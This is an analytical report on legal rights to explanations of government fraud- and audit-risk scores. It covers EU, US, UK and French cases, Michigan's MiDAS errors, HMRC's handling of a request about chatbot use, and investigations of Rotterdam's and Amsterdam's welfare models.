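| The public | That scoring exists and what it is for | 1 and 2 | Slovak reasoning |
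| The person, during the audit | That a model scored them, their score on request, and how their data led to it | 1, 2, 6 and 7 | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, if Article 22 applies; Slovak reasoning |
| The person, in court | Also the criteria, unless state security is at stake | 3 to 5 added | Passenger ruling, by analogy |
| The regulator | The whole system, in confidence | 1 to 7 | Passenger ruling; Slovak reasoning |
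| The court | Everything relevant to the case, including disputed secrets | 1 to 7 | Passenger ruling; *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* |

The scheme lets an agency give people useful information without publishing its weights. A person who learns that the adult son at home counted towards the score can correct the record if he moved out last year, without seeing the full list of variables. A regulator can test whether the model selects one ethnic group too often, which no individual could discover from a single file. The concern that people will game the model applies mainly to public disclosure, so it gives an agency little reason to withhold the model from a regulator or judge who must keep it confidential.

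The scheme depends on people knowing that a model scored them. People must make a request or sue to use most of these rights, and someone who receives an ordinary letter asking for documents has no reason to make a request. Only the Slovak judges clearly made notice the first step, and they left its form to parliament. Without notice, the levels of disclosure reserved for litigants would benefit very few people.

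It also relies on supervisors who examine what agencies tell them, and the credit cases are not encouraging. Hesse's commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, finding no evidence of a breach by SCHUFA. In Vienna, the enforcing authority accepted an explanation that a court had already found inadequate. CK could not have checked that explanation without the expert's list of other people's scores, and the EU judges left a regulator or court to decide how much of such material she could see. A claimant who receives a plausible but false explanation from a benefit office would be in the same position.

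Litigation is also slow. OQ complained in October 2018, and the EU judgment came in December 2023. The courts were still deciding what CK should receive more than five years after she won her first case. An agency that replaces its model every few years could be defending one it no longer uses.

Confidential review also creates a fairness problem, because a judge who sees the weights when the taxpayer does not will hear only the agency's account of them. The passenger ruling avoids this by normally letting the person see the criteria in court, but the criteria then stay secret only until a litigant publishes them. A court could impose a duty of confidentiality on the litigant or show the criteria only to a lawyer or an expert. Someone contesting a €600 repayment is unlikely to have the money for either.

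Even individual explanations can reveal more than the agency intends. Suppose two households know the published weights of the Caf's model. The invented couple learn that they would have avoided the audit with a score of 0.31, and another household, which scored 0.36, learns that it would have avoided its audit with 0.34. By comparing letters, they can place that month's threshold between 0.34 and 0.36. This would do little harm in France, where the threshold changes with the office's workload, but an agency with a fixed cut-off would gradually reveal it through its letters.

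## Rulings in the United States and the United Kingdom

European courts have dealt with risk scores mainly through data protection law and the right to private life. The United States has no general federal data protection law, so people who object to government scoring usually rely on the Constitution. Its due process clauses forbid the federal government and the states to take anyone's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. The clauses bind the state offices that run food benefits, which the federal memorandum on AI does not cover. But they apply only when the government is taking one of these things away, and a person selected for audit has usually lost nothing yet.

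### The test from Mathews v. Eldridge

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government could stop George Eldridge's federal disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The state agency that monitored his condition had sent him a questionnaire in 1972 and later concluded that he was no longer disabled. The Court set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the government owes a person: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistaken loss and the likely value of additional safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

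Lawyers sometimes read the factors as a comparison in which a safeguard is worth requiring if V × (p₀ − p₁) > B, where V is the value of what the person could lose, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a mistake without and with the safeguard, and B is its cost to the government. Suppose a state is about to stop a benefit worth $3,000 a year. If 10 percent of such decisions are wrong when the letter gives no reasons, but only 4 percent when it does, giving reasons saves the average household $180, and the state should give them unless doing so costs more than that per household. The Court did not make this calculation, and it also considered how badly people need the money.

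The comparison shows why the test gives little protection to someone selected for audit. At that point V is a few hours of inconvenience, and the audit is itself a safeguard against mistakes. B also becomes large if the agency persuades a judge that an explanation would help people evade detection.

Although Eldridge lost, he already had much of what people selected by a secret score want. Before stopping payments, the agency gave recipients its reasons, access to the evidence in their file and a chance to reply, and the Court approved the procedure partly because of these steps. Nobody in the case asked why the agency had sent Eldridge the questionnaire.

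### Why selection rarely reaches the test

A 1964 tax case, *United States v. Powell*, explains why American courts seldom ask that question. The IRS wanted to re-examine a laundry company's returns for 1958 and 1959. The usual three-year limit had passed, so it could claim more tax only if there had been fraud. The company's president refused to produce the records until the IRS showed grounds for suspecting fraud.

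The Supreme Court held that the IRS does not need probable cause to demand a taxpayer's records. The IRS must have a legitimate purpose, seek records that are relevant to that purpose and that it does not already have, and follow its own procedures. Judges will not enforce a demand made to harass someone or to press them to settle another dispute, but the taxpayer has to raise the issue. In *United States v. Clarke* (2014), the Court added that a taxpayer who wants to question IRS agents about their motives must point to specific facts that plausibly suggest bad faith, which someone selected by a secret score will rarely have.

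Since *Greenberg's Express* (1974), the US Tax Court has generally refused to look behind a notice of deficiency, the IRS's formal claim for more tax, to see why the agency opened the case. The court decides for itself what the taxpayer owes, and the reason for the audit does not change that amount. The Dutch Supreme Court reasoned in much the same way about its tax office's fraud register. American courts make an exception for selection by race or religion, similar to the one the Dutch court made.

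The argument that an audit takes no property is weakest when an agency withholds money during the audit. The IRS often freezes the part of a refund that comes from the earned income tax credit until it finishes checking the claim, so selection alone leaves the family without that money for months. The IRS can argue that a credit it has not yet approved isn't the family's property. A state that suspended food benefits a household was already receiving would have a harder time making that argument, because courts treat existing benefits as property.

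### Houston's teachers and the score nobody could check

Due process does apply to a score when the score itself causes someone to lose a job or a benefit. Houston's school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the program compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An index below −2 gave the teacher the lowest of five ratings. If students' growth was 3 points below average and the standard error was 1.4, the index would be −2.14. With a standard error of 2, it would be −1.5, one rating higher, so a teacher who knew only the students' results could not predict the rating.

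In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract, and it set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, Education Week (2017) reported. Their contracts counted as property, which gave them a legal basis for their claim that a taxpayer facing an audit lacks. They could sue before being dismissed because they sought an order against the practice rather than damages, and a realistic threat of dismissal was enough for that. The district said it had never dismissed anyone solely over a score, but the judge pointed to letters telling four teachers that the board had accepted a recommendation to terminate them because of a lack of student progress or low growth in their value-added scores.

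Under Fifth Circuit case law, a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reason "in sufficient detail" to show any error in it. The Houston teachers could not show errors in their performance scores because SAS, the company that calculated them, kept its method secret even from the school district. The district did not check the scores and admitted that teachers could not reproduce them. The union's expert could not reproduce them either, despite seeing far more of the code than a teacher could. Even when someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it.

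The judge separated two questions that also arise with risk scores. One is whether the program calculated the score correctly from the right data, and the other is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. For the invented French couple, the first question is whether the Caf's model produces 0.37 for their household, and the second is whether the model predicts overpayments well. An individual explanation can answer the first, but answering the second requires data on many people.

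Courthouse News reported that the judge refused to dismiss the procedural claim. The district won on the other claims, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its code, reasoning that the proper remedy for a policy that relied on a secret method was to end the policy and leave the trade secret alone. In October 2017 the district settled, agreeing not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who could not independently check them. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. The claim never went to trial and no appeal court reviewed the opinion, so other judges need to follow it only if they find its reasoning persuasive.

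### Idaho's budget formula

*K.W. v. Armstrong* is closer to the work of a benefit agency. Idaho pays to support adults with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, the public health program for people on low incomes, and it used a formula to set each person's annual budget from an assessment. After the state revised the formula in 2011, many budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount without explaining the change, and the state at first refused to release the formula, which it considered a trade secret.

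The claimants obtained the formula through the lawsuit, and their experts found serious faults. The state had discarded most of its historical records as unreliable and fitted the formula to the rest. In 2016 a federal judge held that the tool produced arbitrary results and violated due process. The state then settled and agreed to develop a more transparent method.

No single household could have found those faults, because they were in the sample and not in anyone's file. A better letter to each claimant would have explained the number more clearly, but the number would still have been unreliable. The claimants needed the data sources and weights (levels 2 to 4 of the seven) as well as their own results.

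### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Unlike Houston and Idaho, Michigan was looking for fraud, and its unemployment agency let software take a case from the first flag to the finding of fraud. The system, called MiDAS, launched in October 2013 and flagged discrepancies between claimants' records and what employers reported. Its own method created some of these discrepancies. It could spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so that someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have been working and claiming at the same time.

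MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether the person had intentionally given false information, often to an online account they no longer used. The questionnaire did not explain the discrepancy. If the person did not reply within about ten days, or if their answers counted against them, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. The state demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected by seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages.

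The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made with no human involvement and reversed about 93 percent of them. A wider review covered almost 63,000 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. About 85 percent were wrong where the software had decided the case, and about 44 percent where staff had played some part. The cases that reached staff may have differed from the rest, so the gap does not measure exactly how much staff helped. But with so many errors even when staff were involved, an official's involvement is poor evidence that someone examined a flag.

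Claimants then sued in federal and state court. In *Cahoo v. SAS* (2019), a federal appeals court let due process claims against agency officials go ahead, though at that stage, before trial, it had to assume that the claimants' account was true. The claimants also sued contractors, including SAS, the company behind Houston's teacher scores. In *Bauserman*, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the harm occurred, and the time limit for suing began, when the state took a person's money. The state had argued that the time limit began when the agency sent its notices. The ruling helped claimants who had learned of the accusation only when a refund disappeared, but it also supports the agencies' argument that flagging someone does not by itself take anything from them. In 2022 the court allowed claims for damages under the state constitution, and that October the state agreed to a $20 million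 settlement.

### When a flag acts as a finding

A flag is just a prompt for review if an official then gathers evidence and the outcome depends on that evidence. It acts as a finding when the person loses something unless they disprove it. Houston's scores and Michigan's discrepancies acted as findings, whether or not an official signed the letter. The Houston opinion cites a contrasting Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis*, in which the court allowed a judge to consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing because the score did not determine the sentence.

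Audits by post fall somewhere between the two. When the IRS asks a low-wage worker to prove that a child lives with them and gets no reply, it disallows the credit. As in Michigan, the lack of a reply takes the place of evidence. But the IRS explains in its letter which documents it wants, it usually disallows the credit without finding fraud, and the person can go to the Tax Court before paying. A court would probably accept this procedure, though it would be harder to defend if the letter did not identify the doubtful item or if the IRS treated silence as proof of intent.

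When an agency treats a score as a finding, it must explain the score well enough for the person to detect an error, which means disclosing at least levels 6 and 7 and, for a simple model, the weights. When the score only prompts a review, due process requires no disclosure. An agency can therefore keep its model secret by having officials find independent evidence before anyone loses money. That protects people from the worst of what happened in Michigan, but it gives nobody a way to discover that a model keeps selecting the wrong people.

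### Britain: the Elsbury request

The most recent UK ruling was made under freedom of information law and concerned HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. Thomas Elsbury runs a business that specializes in research and development (R&D) tax relief, which reduces a company's tax bill or pays it cash if its research qualifies. Claimants and their advisers had shown him HMRC letters with American spellings, frequent em dashes and arguments that did not fit the facts of the claim. He suspected that officials were writing them with a chatbot.

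On December 14, 2023, he asked HMRC how and why its R&D compliance team used large language models and generative AI. He also asked how HMRC had chosen the models, how it protected companies' confidential research, what effect the tools had on checks, which rules on human oversight applied and what HMRC planned next. HMRC replied on January 8, 2024, that it held the information but would withhold it because disclosure would harm the assessment or collection of tax. It upheld this decision in May after an internal review and added links to general material about the government's use of AI.

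In September 2024, while the Information Commissioner was investigating Elsbury's complaint, HMRC told the Commissioner that its earlier answers had been wrong. HMRC said it should have refused to confirm or deny that it held any information, as the section 31 exemption allows.

The Commissioner accepted the change. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), confirming that HMRC held the information would encourage fraudsters to look for ways around the tools, and denying it would encourage them to think that no such tools existed. Uncertainty was therefore "a powerful deterrent". The Commissioner also accepted that harm was more likely than not. This reasoning is weak because it applies to any method of detection, so an agency could use it to refuse to confirm that it scores anyone. It also fits the facts badly, since HMRC had already told Elsbury twice that it held the information.

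### What the tribunal made of the fraud risk

Elsbury appealed and represented himself at a video hearing on June 27, 2025, which the Commissioner did not attend. The First-tier Tribunal allowed the appeal in August in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). The tribunal called HMRC's reversal "untenable" and compared it to forcing a genie back into its bottle.

On the risk of fraud, the tribunal asked whether disclosure would cause harm that was real and of substance, and how likely that was. It read confidential arguments from HMRC, which Elsbury knew only in summary, and described the risk of more fraud as "unsubstantiated and unevidenced". It did not rule out such a risk in other cases, so an authority with data on how claimants reacted to an earlier disclosure might win.

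The tribunal also held that the Commissioner had weighed the public interest wrongly. It found that the letters pointed to the use of AI, that refusing to answer strengthened the suspicion that officials were using it without permission, and that companies might stop claiming relief they were entitled to. Elsbury said some small firms preferred to repay £5,000 to £10,000 with interest rather than argue with HMRC. He also said annual claims had fallen from between 80,000 and 90,000 to 66,000, and that HMRC now challenged about 20 percent of them, up from between 2 and 5 percent.

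These findings are weaker than the legal ruling. Nobody contested Elsbury's evidence, and spelling and punctuation are a poor guide to who wrote a letter. The panel thought it plausible that distrust explained the fall in claims as much as the deterrence of fraud did, but had no data to separate the two effects. HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026) record that claims were still falling while spending on the reliefs rose from £6.8 billion in 2022–23 to £8.2 billion in 2024–25. These figures do not settle the question either, since small claims may have disappeared because honest firms gave up or because dubious ones did.

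### What HMRC then disclosed

The tribunal ordered HMRC to state, for each part of the request, whether it held the information, and then to supply it or give formal grounds for refusing. The Commissioner did not appeal, and City AM's *HMRC must disclose AI involvement in tax decisions* gave the deadline as September 18, 2025. The Financial Times saw the reply. According to Cattell's *HMRC's plans for AI* (2025), HMRC said that the R&D compliance team did not use generative AI in its work on claims and that the technology "was not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters". The Financial Times also reported suggestions that individual caseworkers might have used it without permission. The accountancy firm Azets notes in *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used* that HMRC gave no details on limiting such informal use.

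HMRC had thus spent more than a year and a half trying to keep secret an answer that was mostly "no". By March 2026 it was volunteering more, telling a public forum that trained staff, including R&D caseworkers, now had Microsoft's assistant Copilot and that it was testing a tool that summarizes claim documents. It had used the summarizing tool only on cases where compliance work was complete, and never for decisions.

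The case did not address how HMRC selects claims for audit. Elsbury asked about language models, not about what goes into the "risk triage of all cases" that HMRC says it carries out for R&D relief, and HMRC says it examines only a limited number in detail. Cattell reports that HMRC described its use of deep learning as risk modeling that combines many parameters into a predictive score at a 2025 conference, so the existence of scoring is already public. HMRC would have a stronger argument for withholding the variables or the threshold. Knowing that officials draft letters with a chatbot hardly helps anyone cheat, but a claimant who knew that the model reacts to a certain ratio of staff costs could adjust the figures. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, has cited a similar concern to withhold parts of a fairness analysis of its own models.

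A request like Elsbury's can lead only to public disclosure. The claimants are companies, which have no right of access under data protection law, and freedom of information law does not let HMRC release details about an identifiable taxpayer. Even if HMRC published its triage criteria, a company it selected would have no legal way to obtain its own score.

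## France's family-benefit score before and after its code was published

HMRC fought to avoid discussing tools it mostly did not use, whereas France's family-benefit agency, the Cnaf, had a working model to protect. The Cnaf is the national fund that oversees the 101 local Caf offices and builds the model they use. It withheld the model's code for years, then published the code of the model's successor.

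### What campaigners obtained and what the Cnaf withheld

The score dates from 2010, when France's data protection authority, the CNIL, authorized it. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, later requested the source code under the law on access to official documents. The Cnaf, the national family-benefit fund, refused to release the version in use, which dated from 2018, citing the exception for documents whose disclosure would harm the detection of offences. The commission that hears such disputes sided with the Cnaf in December 2022. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, a December 2025 brief, the commission reasoned that the model could bring fraud to light even though its purpose was to find overpayments. On this view, the exception depends on the effect of disclosure, so an agency can invoke it even for a model that looks for mistakes.

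The Cnaf released parts of the 2010 and 2014 versions, which it no longer used. Campaigners learned the variables and their weights from these releases. The 2014 model multiplied the odds by 1.85 for a widowed, divorced or separated person whose family situation had changed once in the past 18 months. It also counted the days a person had logged in to the website.

Because of the refusal, the claimants in the lawsuit that followed had to use the weights of models the Cnaf had retired to argue that the current model was discriminatory. The Défenseur des droits told the court that it could not require the claimants to produce information they had no means of obtaining.

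### The release of January 2026

On January 15, 2026, Cnaf published an explanatory note and the four programs that calculate the new score. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents the release as the result of a new ethics policy. The release came two weeks before the written phase of the lawsuit was due to close.

The score is designed to detect overpayments of more than €600 over six months. It now combines two models because, since March 2025, the offices have pre-filled the income declarations of people who receive the *prime d'activité* or the RSA, France's minimum income. The score covers the previous two years, so one file can contain months from before and after that change. A 17-variable model scores the earlier months, an 11-variable model scores the later ones, and the last program weights the two results.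 The Cnaf expects the 17-variable model to disappear around 2027.

La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief filed two weeks after the release, lists many of the published odds ratios. These are some of them:

| Fact about the household | Before pre-filling | After pre-filling |
|---|---|---|
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
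| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| *Prime d'activité* above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Two or more changes in RSA entitlement | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Student child over 16 | 1.5 | Not used |

The weight for having a child over 19 probably rose partly because the second model has no separate variables for students or for children without work. When a regression loses a variable, variables that overlap with it tend to pick up its effect. A published weight therefore does not measure how risky a fact is in itself.

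The invented couple's score of 0.37 came from the first model. If everything else still put them at 10 percent, the second model would multiply their odds of 1/9 by 1.3, 2.1 and 2.6, giving odds of about 0.79, or a probability of 44 percent. With the two periods weighted equally, their final score would be about 0.40.

The Cnaf excluded nationality, gender, address and place of residence to limit the risk of discrimination. It also dropped records of past audits and disputes, and data on behavior such as logins and contacts with the office. It kept the household's economic situation, which it calls unavoidable. Dropping the behavioral data made publication easier, because people could manipulate those variables most easily. The French case therefore doesn't show what happens when an agency publishes a model it had built to stay secret.

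The Cnaf kept the 2018 model secret even after publishing its replacement. According to La Quadrature du Net, the agency filed a brief on January 20, five days after the release, that still defended the secrecy of the code. La Quadrature du Net asked for the 2018 version again on January 28. That version could help people game the current model only through the variables the two share, and the Cnaf has already published the current model's variables. The agency had also released the 2010 and 2014 versions once they were out of use. Its case for withholding the 2018 version is therefore weak, and people selected by that version have the same interest in seeing it as people selected today have in seeing the current one.

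### Which of the seven levels the Cnaf now meets

| Level | Until the end of 2025 | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model exists | Public | Public |
| 2. Purpose and data sources | Public in outline | Public |
| 3. Variables | Retired versions only, on request | Public |
| 4. Weights or code | Retired versions only, on request | Public |
| 5. Threshold | Not public | Not public |
| 6. The person's own score | Not sent to the person | Not sent to the person |
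| 7. Reasons for that score | Not given | Not given |

The missing threshold matters least, because it varies between offices and months. The gap at levels 6 and 7 is more serious. A household could in principle run the four programs on its own file, but few could reconstruct the required two years of averages and benefit changes, along with events that the Cnaf records under internal labels such as "confirmation of student housing". Households can ask the office for their data instead, and Espace de droits, a website backed by several charities, offers tools for such requests.

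Officials may not know the score either. The Cnaf's press material says they rely on "risk scores", but according to its opponents, the agency has argued in court that officials see only a list of files ordered by score. If so, an official who wanted to explain a selection could disclose only the file's place in the list.

### How many checks the score drives

The Cnaf emphasizes how little it uses the model. In 2024 the score led to under 1 percent of 31.5 million checks, and 6.5 percent of the 2.5 million that staff carried out. The first share is small because most checks are automatic comparisons with data from bodies such as the tax office. The Cnaf's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports that such comparisons made up 27.5 million of the 29.2 million checks in 2025.

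Automatic checks matter much less to a household than in-person checks. An automatic check corrected €16 on average, a check on documents €470 and an in-person check €5,730. In-person checks made up 0.3 percent of all checks but 28 percent of the money corrected, counting both overpayments and arrears. The model had selected the household in nearly half of the in-person checks the year before, so its share of all checks badly understates its importance. The Cnaf does not break down the sums by how it selected the file, so the amount corrected through the model's selections is unknown.

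If the score drove 6.5 percent of staff checks, the rest began in some other way, such as an inconsistency in the file, a tip from a partner agency or a random draw. The published code does not cover these other routes, so a household that worked out its score would still not know whether the score had led to its check. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) sued over one such route, checks that the police request through local anti-fraud committees. It counts several thousand of these a year and says the police need only voice a suspicion.

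### Who is in the top 5 percent

The Cnaf's ethics committee, which first met in March 2025, brings together outside experts, Cnaf and Caf staff, board members and representatives of benefit recipients. At its meeting in October 2025, according to minutes published by the Cnaf (2025), members agreed that future minutes should reflect their differing views. The same month, the Cnaf's statistics department gave the committee a study of the households that the 2018 model and its planned successor rank highest. Some of the organizations suing the Cnaf have seats on the committee, and the study ended up in the court file. La Quadrature du Net's December brief gives these percentages for the 2018 model:

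| Household | All recipients | Top 5 percent of scores | Model-driven checks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the RSA | 13 | 49 | 51 |
| Lone mother | 14 | 40 | 45 |
| One adult, foreign national | 8 | 21 | 23 |
| Head of household unemployed | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| Allowance for a disabled child | 3.1 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Couple, both French | 29 | 16 | 17 |

Lone mothers were nearly three times as common among recipients with the highest scores as among all recipients. The figures in the last two columns are close, which suggests officials mostly follow the list and do little to correct its imbalance.

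The briefs do not include percentages for the new model. La Quadrature du Net says that the same groups remain over-represented, but its list for the new model differs slightly. It includes couples with at least one foreign partner and households headed by someone from outside the EU, but does not separately mention foreign nationals living without a partner. Although the new model does not use nationality or gender, lone mothers and many foreign households still rank high in it because income, benefit amounts and family composition carry much of the same information.

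These figures do not show whether the model is unfair, because they compare each group's share of high scores with its share of recipients. A more useful comparison would be with its share of large overpayments. A household that lives mainly on the RSA can be overpaid €600 because of one wrong income figure, while a household on €90 a month would need almost seven months of payments it wasn't entitled to. The Cnaf could compare scores with overpayments using the 12,000 random files on which it trained the new model. If lone mothers scored higher than their rate of overpayment justified, the model would be overestimating their risk. If they did not, the dispute would be about whether the agency should concentrate audits on the poorest households even when its predictions are accurate. Readers cannot settle either question from the published weights, because the code contains neither the error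 rates nor the population data.

### The arguments before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organizations began case no. 498440 in October 2024 with La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024). They asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the Cnaf's refusal to withdraw the score. Ten more groups have since joined, and La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) describes their common aim as a ban on the score. A ban would not by itself give anyone an explanation of their score.

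The Cnaf argues that the only decision is the one to open a check, which a human makes. It cites a table showing that 37 percent of people who scored between 0.9 and 1 were not checked in the following 12 months. The claimants answer that under the SCHUFA judgment the calculation itself can be the decision. They argue that the same table supports them, because the share of people checked rises with the score, from 28 percent for scores of 0.6 to 0.7, to 54, 60 and finally 63 percent in the top band. They add that the table combines offices with different cut-offs and does not distinguish between types of check.

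On the table alone, the score looks less decisive than SCHUFA's, which led to a refusal in almost every case. But the claimants also quote minutes from an ethics committee working group, according to which officials check almost all of the top 1 percent of files because their software sorts by score. One percent of 13.8 million households is about 138,000, and the model drove 166,000 checks in 2024. The comparison is rough because scores change every month, but it is the best evidence that the score decides who is checked, since it suggests that most model-driven checks come from a part of the list where officials have little choice.

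The two sides also dispute whether a check affects people significantly. The Cnaf says it only means they may have to answer questions. The Défenseur des droits disagrees, citing worry, intrusion into private life and a sense of being under suspicion. A study commissioned by the Cnaf and carried out by Vincent Dubois and colleagues at the University of Strasbourg found that officials tend to treat selection by the model as a presumption of fraud. If so, the score also influences how officials conduct the check.

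The Cnaf is in an awkward position because it has to show that the score is useful enough to justify processing the data of millions of people but not so influential that it decides anything. French law permits automated administrative decisions under certain conditions. To keep the Cnaf from using that exception, the claimants argue that a score is not an administrative decision, partly because nobody notifies the household of it. This argument is also awkward, because it makes the lack of notification a reason to forbid the score, when a narrower claim might have sought an order to notify households.

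The claimants argue that the score is disproportionate because a search for overpayments cannot justify as much intrusion as a fight against fraud, and because the Cnaf could use random checks or let staff define the fraud patterns worth pursuing. The Cnaf says in court that its purpose is to fight fraud and that its variables relate directly to that purpose, while its public material emphasises correcting errors and paying people what they are owed. But the model was trained only to find overpayments, so any arrears it uncovers are a by-product. The claimants have a stronger case against the older models than against the new one, because counting logins is harder to defend than looking at the amount of benefit when the aim is to find benefit paid in error.

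French law prohibits discrimination on grounds that include sex, family situation and vulnerability due to a person's economic situation. The claimants allege direct discrimination, because family and benefit variables raise the score, and indirect discrimination, based on percentages in the Cnaf's own study. The Cnaf answers that it already needs these facts to calculate benefits. The claimants argue that using a fact to calculate what someone is owed is different from using it to put them under suspicion. The Cnaf also rejects the study as unreliable, although its own staff wrote it and it covered all recipients in 2024.

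Much of the case depends on who bears the burden of proof. The claimants say that once the figures raise a presumption of discrimination, the Cnaf must justify itself, while the Cnaf says only identified victims can rely on this rule. The Défenseur des droits agreed with the claimants on indirect discrimination and concluded that the Cnaf had not shown that the extra checks on protected groups were necessary and appropriate. The claimants have asked the court to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice if it has doubts.

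The claim of direct discrimination has the broadest implications. If the court accepted it in full, hardly any model trained on benefit files could remain lawful, because almost every fact in those files reveals something about family or income. The ethics committee's working group anticipated this problem in its November 2025 minutes, published by the Caf. It noted that the Council of Europe has since 2017 encouraged agencies to give up targeting models, or at least to justify them very rigorously, and that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid.

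The case appears to be pending. The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net (2026) expected a public hearing that spring, but by early December 2026 there was no public report of a hearing, a judgment or a referral to the Court of Justice. The main claim concerns the refusal of September 2024, when the 2018 model was in use. The claimants therefore added a fallback claim that the refusal became unlawful in January 2026 at the latest, so that the court can also rule on the model whose code is public.

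### No reported gaming so far

The Cnaf did not mention any attempt to game the published model in its results of April 2026, three months after the release. This is weak evidence that no one tried, because the results cover checks from 2025, before the release. The model's variables also respond slowly, since several are averages over 12 months and others count changes over 24. A household that changed its behavior on the day of publication would not see the full effect on its score until January 2028.

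Most of the 11 variables in the second model are hard to game because they are based on benefits the office pays or wages that employers report. A household could hide an adult child or a new self-employed activity, but that would break the reporting rules and was already possible before the code was published.

The second model takes account of how often, and by how much, recipients correct their pre-filled income figures downward. Recipients accept 96 percent of declarations unchanged, so a correction stands out. Reading the code may lead cheats to make fewer corrections, but it may also discourage honest recipients whose employers reported too much income, and they would lose benefits if they did not correct the error.

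Gaming will be difficult to detect because pre-filling is also changing the results. Thomas Desmoulins, who runs audit and anti-fraud policy at the Cnaf, expects checks to recover less in 2026 and 2027 because declarations contain fewer errors. A fall in recoveries would therefore not prove that people had learned to beat the model. New random audits would be more informative. If they revealed more large overpayments among low-scoring households than the model predicted, gaming would be a plausible explanation, since pre-filling should lower those households' error rate.

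## What outside examination of other scoring systems found

The French agency published its weights without the error rates that would show whether the score treats groups fairly. For six other systems, reporters, researchers or public bodies obtained at least some evidence of this kind. Three are Dutch, one is American, one British and one Swedish.

### Rotterdam: reporters with the model itself

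From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture. In an average year, it investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a newsroom that investigates such systems, sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over the code, the list of variables and eventually the trained model (Braun, Constantaras et al., *Suspicion Machines Methodology*).

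Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. But the file behind the charts contained the real records, without names. The city later called this a mistake and asked the reporters to delete the data, which they kept until they had published.

The model is a gradient boosting machine made of 500 small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It uses 315 variables, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Nobody can work out the effect of gender by reading 500 trees, so the reporters measured it by experiment. They ran the model on two copies of the data, one with everyone set to male and the other with everyone set to female. They counted a person as flagged if the score fell in the range of the top 10 percent.

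The model flagged 1.25 times as many people when everyone was a woman, and 2.2 times as many when everyone had poor Dutch as when everyone had good Dutch. When the reporters combined several characteristics, it flagged migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men. Age had the largest effect, and younger people scored higher. The training data included only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have included about 880, so the model had little data on the group it scored as riskiest.

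The city's own evaluation showed that the model was only 50 percent better than random selection at finding violations. Random checks found one in about 21 percent of cases. If the same ratio held in practice, roughly two thirds of the people the model flagged had broken no rule.

Because the reporters did not have the outcomes of the investigations, they could show that the model flagged some groups more often, but not whether those groups broke the rules more often. Even with the outcomes, they would have been unsure, because the training data mixed random checks with anonymous tips and investigations of whole categories of people, such as young men in one neighborhood.

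Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021. According to a WIRED story on the website of the Rainforest Journalism Fund, external auditors had found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could lead to bias. The city accepted the reporters' findings and said it had changed the variables four times without removing the bias. It promised "maximum transparency" for a successor model but declined to share details about that model.

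### Amsterdam: a readable model that still failed

Amsterdam designed its model, Smart Check, to avoid these problems. It scored new welfare applications using 15 variables, none of which recorded gender or ethnic background. It was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each variable so that staff can see what produced a score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

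Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts that the city complied immediately when reporters asked for the code and documents in January 2023. Data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the city ran tests that the reporters designed and gave them only the totals. This method could work for other agencies, but outsiders have to trust the agency's calculations, and Amsterdam could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

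The totals show how much a verdict on fairness depends on the measure. These are the percentages for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6 | 33.3 |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9 | 43.9 |

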